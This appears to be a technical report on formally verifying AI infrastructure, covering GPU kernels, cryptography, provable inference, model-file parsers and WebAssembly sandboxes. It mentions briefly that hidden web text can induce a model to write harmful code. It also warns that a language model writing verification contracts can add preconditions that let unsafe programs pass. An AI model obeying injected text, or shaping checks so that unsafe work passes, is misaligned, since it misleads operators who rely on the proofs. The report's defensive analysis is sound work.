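GPUVerify (2012) can prove that a program has no races, however many threads it uses. It reasons about two arbitrary threads, because any race must involve at least two. It also checks that all threads in a group reach each barrier, a point where they wait for one another. But GPUVerify and similar tools support only a small part of CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. The fastest programs now depend on features outside that part, such as background copies and special instructions for multiplying matrices.

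Several newer tools use VerCors, which gives each thread permissions for memory locations. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any positive fraction to read it, and the permissions for one location cannot total more than 1. Two threads can therefore read the same location with 1/2 each, but two writers would need a total of 2, so the proof fails. The programmer has to write annotations that state which threads hold which permissions and how permissions transfer between threads at barriers. This takes time and expertise, so researchers now have language models write the annotations, as they do with proofs for systems code.

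### Annotations written by language models

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the annotations and revise them whenever VerCors rejects the proof. It was tested on KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs for which models have to write fast GPU versions. On the benchmark's first level, it proved up to 74% of the generated programs free of memory errors and races, taking about three minutes each on average. It proved only 14% equivalent to the PyTorch reference.

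KernelArmor, a later system from some of the same researchers, extends VerCors to many of the missing CUDA features. The team tested it on 740 implementations containing 1,370 GPU programs. It proved 11.4% of the implementations safe, reported potential bugs in 78.6%, and reached no verdict on the other 10%. The lower success rate doesn't mean that the newer tool is worse, because the tests include harder programs. Language models wrote 648 of the implementations for KernelBench, and some of the reported bugs may need inputs that the surrounding software never supplies, so the 78.6% is not an estimate of how many GPU programs in use are broken.

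Results were more encouraging when KernelArmor was used while an AI agent optimized programs. All 77 attempts ended with a verified program, and the average speedup was 99% of what the agent achieved without verification. If this holds up elsewhere, requiring a safety proof for new GPU programs would make them only slightly slower.

The main weakness of these systems is that the language model writes the contract as well as the hints for proving it. If the model adds a precondition that real calls don't meet, VerCors can accept a dangerous program. The ProofWright paper's claim that "we will never verify a program that is incorrect" therefore holds only relative to the contract. KernelArmor confirms that the model changed only annotations, and it compares the preconditions with the calling code when that code is available. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels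 Correct and Safe*, tell their agent to assume as little as possible but acknowledge that they can't enforce this. A reviewer who accepts such a proof should read the preconditions, and the calling program should check them before it launches the GPU program.

### Rounding and the meaning of "same result"

Equivalence is harder to prove than safety partly because computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. The calculation

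(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

is exact. In the calculation 10^8 + (−10^8 + 1), the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the nearest available number is −100,000,000. The result is therefore

10^8 + (−10^8) = 0.

GPU programs routinely change the order of additions so that many threads can work at once. A test that requires identical bits would reject many programs that nobody considers wrong, so testers usually allow a tolerance. By a standard estimate, the rounding error of a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For the three numbers above, that is about 24, and a tolerance that large would also accept a program that omits the 1.

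| Requirement | Reordered sum, result 0 | Sum that omits the 1, result 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Fails | Fails |
| Within 24 of the exact sum | Passes | Passes |
| Equal over real numbers | Passes | Fails |

TensorRight and TrainVerify use real arithmetic because a proof over real numbers distinguishes the harmless change from the bug. Such a proof can't show how far the computed result may differ from the exact one, so engineers still need an error bound or numerical tests. Those tests work better with inputs of similar size. If all three numbers are close to 1, the estimated error is less than one millionth, and a missing term is obvious.

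Browne and colleagues prove that a generated program and its reference return equal results in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They chose 30 KernelBench problems that their tools could translate into Lean and found generated programs that had passed ordinary tests but did not match the reference. Their method treats functions such as the exponential as unknown, so a proof holds whatever these functions return, provided that both programs use the same ones. This condition can fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the generated program on a GPU, because their libraries may round differently. A proof of exact equality also generally requires both programs to add numbers in the same order, which rules out many useful optimizations.

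### The compiler fault that affected Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how rounding and a compiler fault both affected a deployed model. To generate text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random from the likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, the code calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4002, for example, round to the same number in the 16-bit format but remain different in 32 bits. Operations at different precisions could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the code sometimes dropped the most likely token.

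Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault. XLA's approximate top-k operation, a fast way to find the most likely tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behavior also depended on unrelated operations nearby and on whether debugging tools were turned on.

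Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Its engineers reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September. The post-mortem also covers two faults that no compiler proof would have prevented, a misconfigured server and a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

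None of the proof tools described above would have caught either of the two XLA problems. TensorRight and TrainVerify ignore precision and assume that operations such as top-k work correctly, and the tools for GPU programs don't support TPUs. The precision mismatch wasn't a compiler bug, because XLA has a documented setting, on by default, that permits the extra precision. A proof that XLA met its specification would therefore have succeeded. To find the mismatch, Anthropic would have needed a floating-point proof of its own sampling code that took this setting into account.

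A correctness proof of the approximate top-k operation, including its translation to TPU code, could have caught the second fault. The specification would have needed to state which errors are acceptable, for example that the operation may miss unlikely tokens but must always return the most likely one. That rule is easy to write, but proving that the code follows it would require a formal model of the TPU and of much of XLA.

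A check while the model runs would take far less work. After each top-k operation, the software could find the highest probability in the full list and confirm that the operation returned it. Both values must have the same precision, or the check would repeat the original mistake. Anthropic chose the simpler solution of switching to exact top-k, which its engineers found was no longer prohibitively slow. Exact top-k is also much easier to test, because it has only one correct answer apart from ties. The engineers also moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

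## Choosing verified cryptography

Cryptography is the easiest verified software to adopt because several widely used products already contain it. An AI cluster needs cryptography in four main places. Machines use the TLS protocol to encrypt connections with users and one another. Storage systems encrypt model weights so that no one can read them from a stolen disk without the key. Publishers sign model files, and servers can check the signature before they load the weights. Attestation also relies on signatures, such as an NVIDIA GPU's signature on its attestation report.

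These uses can depend on one another. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces research on protecting both weights and user data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a security chip in that scheme measures every stage of the boot process, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. A key server with a faulty signature check could give the keys to a tampered machine.

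AI infrastructure uses a handful of algorithms for nearly all of its cryptography. X25519 and the newer ML-KEM let two machines agree on a secret key, ECDSA and ML-DSA produce signatures, AES-GCM encrypts data and detects changes to it, and SHA-2 computes hashes. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Proofs about a library show that its code implements these algorithms correctly, but not that the algorithms are hard to break.

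### Three properties of cryptographic code

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) sorts most bugs in libraries such as OpenSSL into memory errors, wrong results and side channels. For each type, a verifier can try to prove a corresponding property.

Memory safety means the same here as for the copy function. The 2014 Heartbleed flaw let attackers read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL, which could expose a server's private key.

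The second property is functional correctness, which means that the code computes what the algorithm's mathematical definition specifies. Testing is a poor substitute for proof because some errors appear only for very rare inputs. A processor usually handles 64 bits at a time, so a library may store a 256-bit number in four pieces. When the lowest piece is 2^64 − 1, adding 1 must carry into the next piece. If the code drops this carry, about one random test in 2^64 will expose the error. At a billion tests per second, finding it would take nearly 600 years on average, but an attacker who can choose the input may need only one attempt.

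The third property is that secrets never affect which branches the code takes or which memory addresses it uses. Programmers call such code constant-time, although its running time may still depend on public values such as a message's length. Here are two ways to compare n bytes:

```
equal_early(a, b, n):
    for i from 0 to n - 1:
        if a[i] ≠ b[i]: return false
    return true

equal_constant(a, b, n):
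    d = 0
    for i from 0 to n - 1:
        d = d OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
    return d = 0
```

Both functions return the same answer. Suppose a server uses the first one to check a secret 16-byte code that authenticates a message. An attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, and the correct value makes the server take slightly longer because the loop runs once more. Repeating this for each byte takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 for guessing the whole code. In practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays. The second function always examines all n bytes, so its running time doesn't reveal how many leading bytes are correct.

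To prove this property, a verifier can add a record of every branch and memory address to the model of the program. For public input p and any two secrets s and s′, the proof must show that

record(p, s) = record(p, s′).

This property is noninterference, where the record is what the attacker observes. HACL*, a verified library described below, enforces it through types. The type of a secret number has no operation for branching on it or using it as an array index, so code that does either fails type checking.

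Compilers can introduce timing leaks that the source code avoids. In 2024 the security researcher Antoon Purnal showed that some versions of Clang had turned a branch-free part of ML-KEM's reference code into a branch on a secret, and he recovered a key within minutes. Bhargavan says that, for this reason, his company's library gives no formal guarantee against side channels in the compiled program. Some processors also take longer to execute an instruction on some values than on others, which a proof about branches and addresses doesn't cover.

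### The libraries in use

HACL* began at the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers write each algorithm in F*, a language with a built-in verifier, and prove memory safety and functional correctness there. The KaRaMeL tool then translates the code into C. EverCrypt adds a common interface and selects the fastest version for the processor. Some versions include assembly code with its own proofs.

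Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates code instead of verifying existing code. The user supplies a prime number and a word size, and the tool produces routines for arithmetic modulo that prime and a Rocq proof that they are correct. The proof covers the part of elliptic-curve cryptography where dropped carries tend to occur, but not the code that calls these routines.

Amazon's AWS-LC library combines proved and unproved parts. Its arithmetic comes from s2n-bignum, a set of assembly routines with proofs in the HOL Light proof assistant. These proofs cover the machine code itself, so a compiler can't invalidate them or introduce new branches. For ML-KEM, AWS-LC uses a C implementation with proofs of memory safety but not of full correctness, plus Arm assembly routines with correctness proofs.

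| Library | Proved part | Products that include it | Main unproved part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Most modern algorithms | Firefox, Linux, Python | C stubs and the C compiler |
| Fiat-Crypto | Arithmetic modulo a prime | Google's BoringSSL, Go | Curve operations and protocols |
| AWS-LC with s2n-bignum | Large-number and curve arithmetic; some hashing and encryption | Amazon's services | Most of the remaining library |
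| s2n-tls | Message authentication, random numbers, order of handshake messages | Amazon's services | Most of the protocol code |

An AI cluster may already contain verified cryptography. Kubernetes is written in Go, whose standard library includes verified Fiat-Crypto routines for several elliptic curves. But Python programs, including most serving engines, usually open TLS connections through OpenSSL, which is largely unverified. An operator has to check which library each program uses.

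Speed is rarely a reason to reject verified cryptography. *EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2020) measured X25519 on an Intel processor and found its mix of verified C and assembly to be about 1% faster than the best unverified assembly. Fiat-Crypto's C code took over a quarter more cycles than EverCrypt in that test, though later work has narrowed the gap by generating assembly. Amazon reported that s2n-bignum raised the rate of RSA signatures on its Graviton2 processors by 33% to 94%, depending on key size. The gain came from better assembly code, which the proofs made less risky to deploy.

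### Why cryptography came first

A cryptographic routine takes bytes and returns bytes, needs no drivers, and shares little state with other programs, so its specification can be a few pages of mathematics. That specification also seldom changes. The definition of X25519 has stayed the same for years, whereas a serving engine gains features every few weeks.

Bhargavan puts HACL* at 245,000 lines of F*, from which the tools generate 135,000 lines of code. That is less than two lines of verified source per line of output, compared with nearly 30 lines of proof per line of C in seL4. The comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage, because an SMT solver does much of its proving. Even so, in his slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan lists only three researchers and four doctoral students for the main effort. He also claims there that a verified implementation probably exists for any modern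 algorithm.

None of the twelve flaws in serving and container software discussed earlier were in cryptographic code, so switching to a verified library wouldn't have stopped those attacks. The reasons to switch are that it takes little work where a compatible library exists, and that a mistake in cryptographic code can expose every connection or key that relies on it.

### The flaws in and around libcrux

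HACL* has had bugs in its nine years of use. According to Bhargavan, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found mistakes in the 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, for example in code for processors that store bytes in a different order.

A more serious dispute concerns libcrux, a Rust library from Bhargavan's company, Cryspen. It combines translated HACL* code with new implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's marketing as promising "the highest level of assurance" and reports several vulnerabilities. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, a paper released with that post and later expanded, counts thirteen in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. He places nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code. These are the ones he singles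 out:

| Flaw | Inside the proof's scope, on Kobeissi's account |
|---|---|
| Byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal | No |
| Missing check of X25519 results | No |
| Nonce reuse after an integer overflow | No |
| Two departures from the standard when checking ML-DSA signatures | No |
| Wrong constant for decompression in ML-KEM | Yes |
| Missing inverse transform in ML-KEM | Yes |
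| False proof about converting ML-KEM data to bytes | Yes |
| Wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA | Yes |

Flaws outside the proof can be just as dangerous as those inside it. A nonce is a number that must be different for each message encrypted under one key. AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream K and combines it with the message P to give C = P XOR K. If two messages share a nonce, they share K, and

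C₁ XOR C₂ = P₁ XOR P₂.

An eavesdropper who knows one message can then read the other. A perfect proof of AES-GCM wouldn't help, because the caller broke its precondition.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026 and acknowledged two bugs, one in a wrapper around HACL* code and one in a substitute for a processor-specific instruction. He had introduced the second himself, and his test machines never ran that code. He maintained that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. It also says Cryspen blocked the firm's GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work "constructively" and be patient.

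Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code, and on this point Kobeissi has the better argument. If a specification contains an error, the running program may still give correct answers, but the proof can't support the claim buyers care about, which is that the program follows the published standard. For example, ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a special representation and then converts the result back. If a specification omits the conversion, a program that follows the standard can't also satisfy that specification, so any apparent proof that it does must depend on a false assumption or an unchecked step.

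The ML-DSA flaw involved such an assumption. Some proofs took the behavior of Intel's vector instructions as given, and Kobeissi says the specification of multiplication they relied on was wrong. A proof assistant will accept a result that follows from a false assumption. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*, and brings the firm's count to sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects.

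Cryspen has since promised, in *libcrux 0.0.4*, to publish a security advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026. It still calls the library pre-release and does not support any version. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but the two projects differ considerably in how they document the limits of their proofs and rerun the proofs after changes. An operator should therefore ask for a list of the functions proved for each algorithm and processor, and check that the cluster's machines run those versions. For key exchange and encryption in production, the proved parts of AWS-LC or HACL* are a safer choice today than libcrux.

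### FlashProve and proofs about individual replies

A verified library protects the connection to a server, but the customer still can't tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply.

The provider first publishes a commitment c, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. For a prompt x and a reply y, the proof then establishes that the provider knows weights W for which

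commit(W) = c and model(W, x) = y.

The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short compared with the computation and designed to reveal nothing about W. Because the customer checks the result, the driver, operating-system kernel and serving engine are no longer in the trusted computing base for this property. If an attacker took over the server and altered a reply, no valid proof would exist for the altered text, but the attacker could still read the prompts.

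Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
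| Commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, valid for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | about 72 times; 94 times at the heaviest load |

At that speed, a full request takes about nine seconds to prove. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. The overhead is still too high for routine use. Proving every request would take about 72 extra GPUs for each GPU that processes prompts, while proving a random one in 100 would take about 0.72 of a GPU. Spot checks would deter cheating only if the provider had to answer before learning which requests the customer would pick.

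FlashProve includes two proof checkers. The slower one is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the protocol's soundness theorem, which limits the chance that a false claim passes. The faster one is written in C++ and has no such proof, though the two agreed on every test. A customer could use the C++ checker daily and recheck disputed proofs with the Lean one. Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

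The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally verified either. A bug in that program shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a side channel that Anthropic left out of scope.

The larger obstacle is that FlashProve proves statements about an integer-arithmetic version of the model that always picks the most likely token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check. FlashProve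 also handles at most 1,024 tokens and supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their parameters for each token. According to its repository, the code is unmaintained.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking randomly chosen parts of the original floating-point computation instead, allowing for rounding. The default settings tolerate a provider that skips almost half of the computation. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The preprint is by a single independent researcher. In its main result, each proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

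FlashProve's most realistic use for now is in outside evaluations. An evaluator could test an integer version of a model on short prompts and later request proofs that the provider still serves the same weights. The provider would also have to offer the integer version to customers, and Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to do so for Claude.

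## Reading model files and network messages safely

A valid signature on a model file shows who published it, but not that it is safe to load. Operators download models from strangers, and even a well-known publisher may have lost control of its account. The program that loads the file should therefore assume that an attacker chose every byte.

Some formats let a file run code on the machine that loads it. Others contain only data, so a malicious file must exploit a bug in the program that reads it. A verified parser removes such bugs, but it can't make a format safe if the format lets files run code by design.

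### Pickle and the data-only formats

Pickle, the Python format used in vLLM's unsafe messages, also stores model weights. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes that files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth typically use it. A scanner can search a pickle for dangerous instructions before anyone loads it, but a clean scan is weak evidence of safety because the scanner would have to recognise every harmful function in every library the pickle might call.

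Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, released the safetensors format in 2022 to solve this problem. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that a safetensors file holds numeric data, such as weights, but no executable code. More than 700,000 models on the site used it by 2025, though that number doesn't show how many others still depend on pickle.

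Operators can easily lose this protection. A safetensors file doesn't include the model's architecture, so the loading program has to get it elsewhere. If the program runs Python code that came with the download, an attacker can put harmful instructions in that code. Converting an old model to safetensors usually means loading the pickle once. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) reported arbitrary code execution in the PyTorch conversion tool. Operators should run conversions on an isolated machine.

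GGUF and ONNX, two other common formats, also hold data. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and developers use ONNX to move models between frameworks.

### A size that wraps to zero

Here is a careless reader for a tensor whose elements take 8 bytes each:

```
load(file, count):
    size = count * 8
    if size > bytes left in file: reject
    buffer = allocate(size)
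    for i from 0 to count - 1:
        buffer[i] = next 8 bytes of file
```

Suppose the file declares 2^61 elements. The true size is 2^61 × 8 = 2^64 bytes, but a 64-bit variable can hold at most 2^64 − 1, so the result wraps to 0. The size check passes because 0 is never more than the number of bytes left. The program then allocates an empty or tiny buffer and copies the file's contents past its end.

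A contract can exclude this by using ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap. Let c be the number of elements, w the size of each and r the number of bytes left in the file. The reader must accept the tensor exactly when

c × w ≤ r,

and on success the buffer must hold a copy of the next c × w bytes. The code can't safely compute c × w before it knows that the product fits. It can instead test whether c is at most r / w, rounded down. For whole numbers the two conditions are equivalent, and the division can't overflow.

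Most tensors have several axes, and the reader multiplies their lengths to count the elements. A tensor with axes of length 2^40, 2^40 and 0 has no elements, but multiplying from left to right overflows before reaching the 0. A reader that rejects every overflow would reject this tensor, while one that checks for a 0 first would accept it. Both readers are memory-safe, so the specification has to define which behavior is correct.

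### Flaws in readers of model files

The main safetensors reader had this kind of fault even though it is written in Rust. Trail of Bits found that its size calculations might overflow and that it didn't check tensor offsets against the total size of the data. Offsets matter because, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025), inference engines can read the header alone and then use it to load individual tensors on demand.

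Safetensors has since published a reader with stricter checks. It takes the header's length n from the file, adds 8 with an overflow check, and rejects the file if n + 8 exceeds the file's length L. It then works out where the last tensor ends, at position e in the data, and requires e + 8 + n = L. This last sum has no overflow check, but a short argument shows that a wrapped result can't pass the test. Since e is less than 2^64, a wrapped sum would satisfy

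e + 8 + n − 2^64 < 8 + n ≤ L,

so it could not equal L. Verus would nevertheless reject the line until the programmer ruled out the overflow. That would be a real improvement, because in a build that stops on overflow, the malformed file would crash the program.

Other software that reads the same format doesn't automatically have these checks. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* reports an out-of-bounds read in a separate C reader. That project applied fuzzing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs, only to its older C++ interface. A researcher's disclosure on Hugging Face, *llama.cpp GGUF loader*, describes malformed files that trigger memory errors in llama.cpp. The files contain no executable code and demonstrate only a crash, but an out-of-bounds write can sometimes let an attacker do more than crash the program.

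### What a proved parser guarantees

Verified parsers are always memory-safe, and they usually come with a proof that they accept exactly the inputs the format allows. For example, *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which uses the EverParse parser generator to check access requests, states that the generated function returns true if and only if the input is long enough and its fields satisfy the written constraints.

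A further property concerns the serializer, the code that writes values as bytes. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* expresses agreement between the two with a pair of equations. For every message m and every valid input b,

parse(serialize(m)) = m and serialize(parse(b)) = b.

The equation on the left means that a reader recovers what the writer wrote. The one on the right holds only if each message has a single valid encoding. JSON, the text format of safetensors headers, allows more than one. For example, {"a":1} and {"a": 1} differ by a space but have the same meaning. Reading a file and writing it back can therefore change its hash and invalidate its signature.

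Ambiguous input can lead a security check to approve different data from what the engine loads. For example, if a JSON object contains the same name twice, the check's parser may keep the first value and the engine's parser the last. Trail of Bits warned that the safetensors format left some JSON behavior underspecified. Proving that each parser meets its own specification wouldn't help if the specifications resolve the ambiguity differently.

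None of these properties concerns what the model does. A correct parser will faithfully load weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

### How EverParse hardened Hyper-V

EverParse generates parsers from descriptions of formats, so its users don't write proofs. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, describe a version that produces C code for existing programs. The developer writes a description in 3D, a language that resembles C's type definitions but allows conditions on fields. In simplified notation, the tensor above might look like this:

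```
Tensor(Remaining):
    count: 64-bit integer, where count <= Remaining / 8
    data:  count * 8 bytes
```

EverParse translates the description into F*, the language used for HACL*, and checks that its arithmetic is safe. Without the condition on count, it would reject the description because count × 8 could overflow. EverParse then combines small parsers that its developers already proved correct, simplifies the result and translates it to C. The proof depends on F*, the Z3 solver, the C translator and the front end that reads 3D.

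Microsoft used this version for Virtual Switch, the part of its Hyper-V hypervisor that carries network traffic for virtual machines. The switch runs in the host's kernel, so a parsing bug could give a malicious guest control of the host. EverParse code replaced hand-written parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message.

The guest can change some of these messages in memory while the host checks them. Swamy and colleagues prove that the generated code never reads the same byte twice, so the host never rereads a length it has already checked. This rules out one form of the late-change fault in the Container Toolkit.

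| Format | Lines of 3D | Lines of generated C, without headers | Time to generate and verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | 27 | 150 | 4.8 seconds |
| IPv4 | 78 | 556 | 7.4 seconds |
| TCP | 279 | 1,689 | 11.1 seconds |
| All Virtual Switch formats | 5,026 | 22,393 | 82.1 seconds |

Microsoft required the new parsers to use at most 2% more processor cycles per byte than the old code. Swamy and colleagues report that the parsers met this limit and ran slightly faster in some configurations, where the old code had made extra copies. The team didn't publish the detailed measurements, so outsiders can't check the result.

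Fuzzing found no bugs in the generated code. Several existing fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected their malformed inputs before the inputs reached the rest of the code. The team then helped build fuzzers that produce only valid messages.

The proof doesn't cover the rest of the switch. 3D also has actions, small pieces of code that copy out fields or perform extra checks during parsing. EverParse proves that actions are memory-safe, but not that they do what the developer intended. One Hyper-V message relied on actions to check that the counts in one array matched the number of entries in another. The offset checks in a model file would raise a similar problem.

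### Vest for programs in Rust

Many newer model readers are written in Rust, for which *Vest* (Cai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) may be a better fit. Vest generates Rust parsers and serializers and verifies them with Verus. A developer might describe a message as a type, a length and a value whose layout depends on the type. Vest builds the parser from components for pairs, choices and repetitions. Each component has its own proofs, and Verus checks that they still hold when the components are combined.

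The team tested Vest on Bitcoin blocks, TLS 1.3 handshake messages and WebAssembly programs, and found it as fast as the established Rust libraries for these formats, or faster. The Bitcoin test used 1,000 blocks totaling about 670 megabytes, so the result doesn't come only from tiny messages. Not every verified parser is built for speed. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for a compact binary format, but its table comparing verified parsers doesn't list this parser as having an efficient implementation.

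Generated Vest code verifies within seconds, whereas Cai and colleagues say EverParse takes several hours on their test formats. But they used the 2019 version of EverParse, and the table above shows that the later version for C can be much quicker.

Vest is still a research project. Cai and colleagues are still working on several features, including support for recursive formats, which can contain themselves. According to Vest's documentation, many real formats don't satisfy all the properties Vest can prove, for instance because they accept several encodings of the same value.

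### Building a verified reader for models

Nobody appears to have published a verified reader for safetensors, GGUF or ONNX. OxiLLaMa's GGUF reader, for example, is written in ordinary Rust. The existing tools suggest how much work a verified reader would take.

| Format | Header | Main obstacle to a verified reader |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | JSON text | Verified JSON parser, plus checks on offsets |
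| GGUF | Binary | Nested arrays, plus checks on offsets |
| ONNX | Protocol Buffers, a binary message format | Graphs that can contain other graphs |

GGUF is probably the easiest format to write a verified parser for. GGML's *GGUF* specification is about 800 lines long, but much of it explains the names and meanings of metadata fields, which a parser can treat as plain strings and numbers. The layout seems about as complex as that of IPv4 or TCP, so a formal description might take 100 to 300 lines. Arrays can contain arrays, but a parser could support a fixed number of levels and reject anything deeper. An engineer who already knows Vest or EverParse might need a few weeks to write the parser and prove that every tensor lies inside the file.

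Safetensors has a shorter specification, but its header is JSON text, while EverParse and Vest are designed for binary formats. Full JSON is also recursive. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents PulseParse, which can handle recursion and has a verified parser for CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. Safetensors doesn't need full JSON, because its headers have a fixed structure with at most three levels. A verified parser for this subset, including the offset checks, might take one to three months.

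AI models could shorten this. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks from verified Rust systems, at an average cost of about $14. The tasks from Vest needed an average of 14 lines of proof annotations, compared with 43 across all projects. But where the format's documentation is vague, the developers would have to decide what the format should mean, because a model can't. They would then have to run the new parser on many published model files to see which ones it rejects.

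It takes less work to prove only that a parser can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. Amazon did this for the code that reads its storage system's data, using the tool described in *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024). The same method could check a safetensors reader on short headers, but not on every header the format permits, since Safetensors' *tensor.rs* allows headers of up to 100 million bytes.

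Operators who can't replace the reader in their serving engine could put a verified program in front of it. This program would check the publisher's signature, parse the header and write a new one in one fixed style, with no repeated names or unusual spacing. It would copy the weights unchanged and sign the new file with the operator's key. The engine's reader would then receive only simple, valid headers, which leaves an attacker far fewer ways to reach its bugs.

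## Running untrusted code in WebAssembly and similar sandboxes

AI services often run code that nobody at the company has read. A chatbot may write and run a short Python program to analyse a spreadsheet. Agents install packages and run tests, and customers add plug-ins that the service calls while answering a request. Any of this code may be faulty or hostile, and text hidden in a web page can induce a model to write harmful code.

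The operator has to decide how much this code may share with its neighbours.

| Boundary | What neighbours still share |
|---|---|
| In-process sandbox | One process, its addresses, the sandbox's runtime and the operating-system kernel |
| Process | The operating-system kernel, and any files and network access that its settings don't restrict |
| Container | The operating-system kernel |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware |

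Stronger separation usually adds more overhead. Yedidia (2023), in *Classic Software Fault Isolation and WebAssembly*, lists slow starts and slow switching among the drawbacks of hardware-based isolation. Separate processes also have to exchange messages, which *Gobi* (2019) notes can add high overhead for parts that work closely together. Calling into an in-process sandbox takes little longer than a function call, according to Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*. However, an in-process sandbox relies on a compiler or checker for the separation that hardware provides between processes.

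### Confining every memory access

In-process sandboxes use software fault isolation, a technique from 1993. The host program reserves a region of addresses for the untrusted code and runs only machine code that can't read, write or jump outside it.

One way to enforce this is masking. Suppose the region holds 4 GiB, or 2^32 bytes, and starts at an address B that is a multiple of 2^32. Before each access to an address a, the code computes

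a′ = B + (a mod 2^32)

and uses a′ instead. The remainder is always between 0 and 2^32 − 1, so a′ lies in the region whatever a was. If B is 5 × 2^32, an attempt to read address 7 × 2^32 + 100 reads 5 × 2^32 + 100. Masking doesn't change addresses that were already in the region. A faulty program may damage its own data, but not the host's.

The other way is to leave the addresses around the region unmapped, so that the processor stops any access to them. These guard pages need no extra instructions, but they work only if no access can reach past them. With either method, the sandbox also has to restrict jumps, or the code could skip the mask.

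### Why 8 GiB is enough for WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction set designed for running code in browsers, and compilers for C, Rust and many other languages can target it. It has fewer than 200 instructions, whereas Bosamiya and colleagues cite estimates of 1,500 to 6,000 for x86-64. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates the program into machine code and handles the program's requests for files and other resources.

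A WebAssembly program refers to its memory by a 32-bit index i, and each load or store can add a fixed 32-bit offset o. The runtime adds both to the base address B, using 64-bit arithmetic. Each number is at most 2^32 − 1, so

i + o ≤ 2 × (2^32 − 1) = 2^33 − 2 < 2^33.

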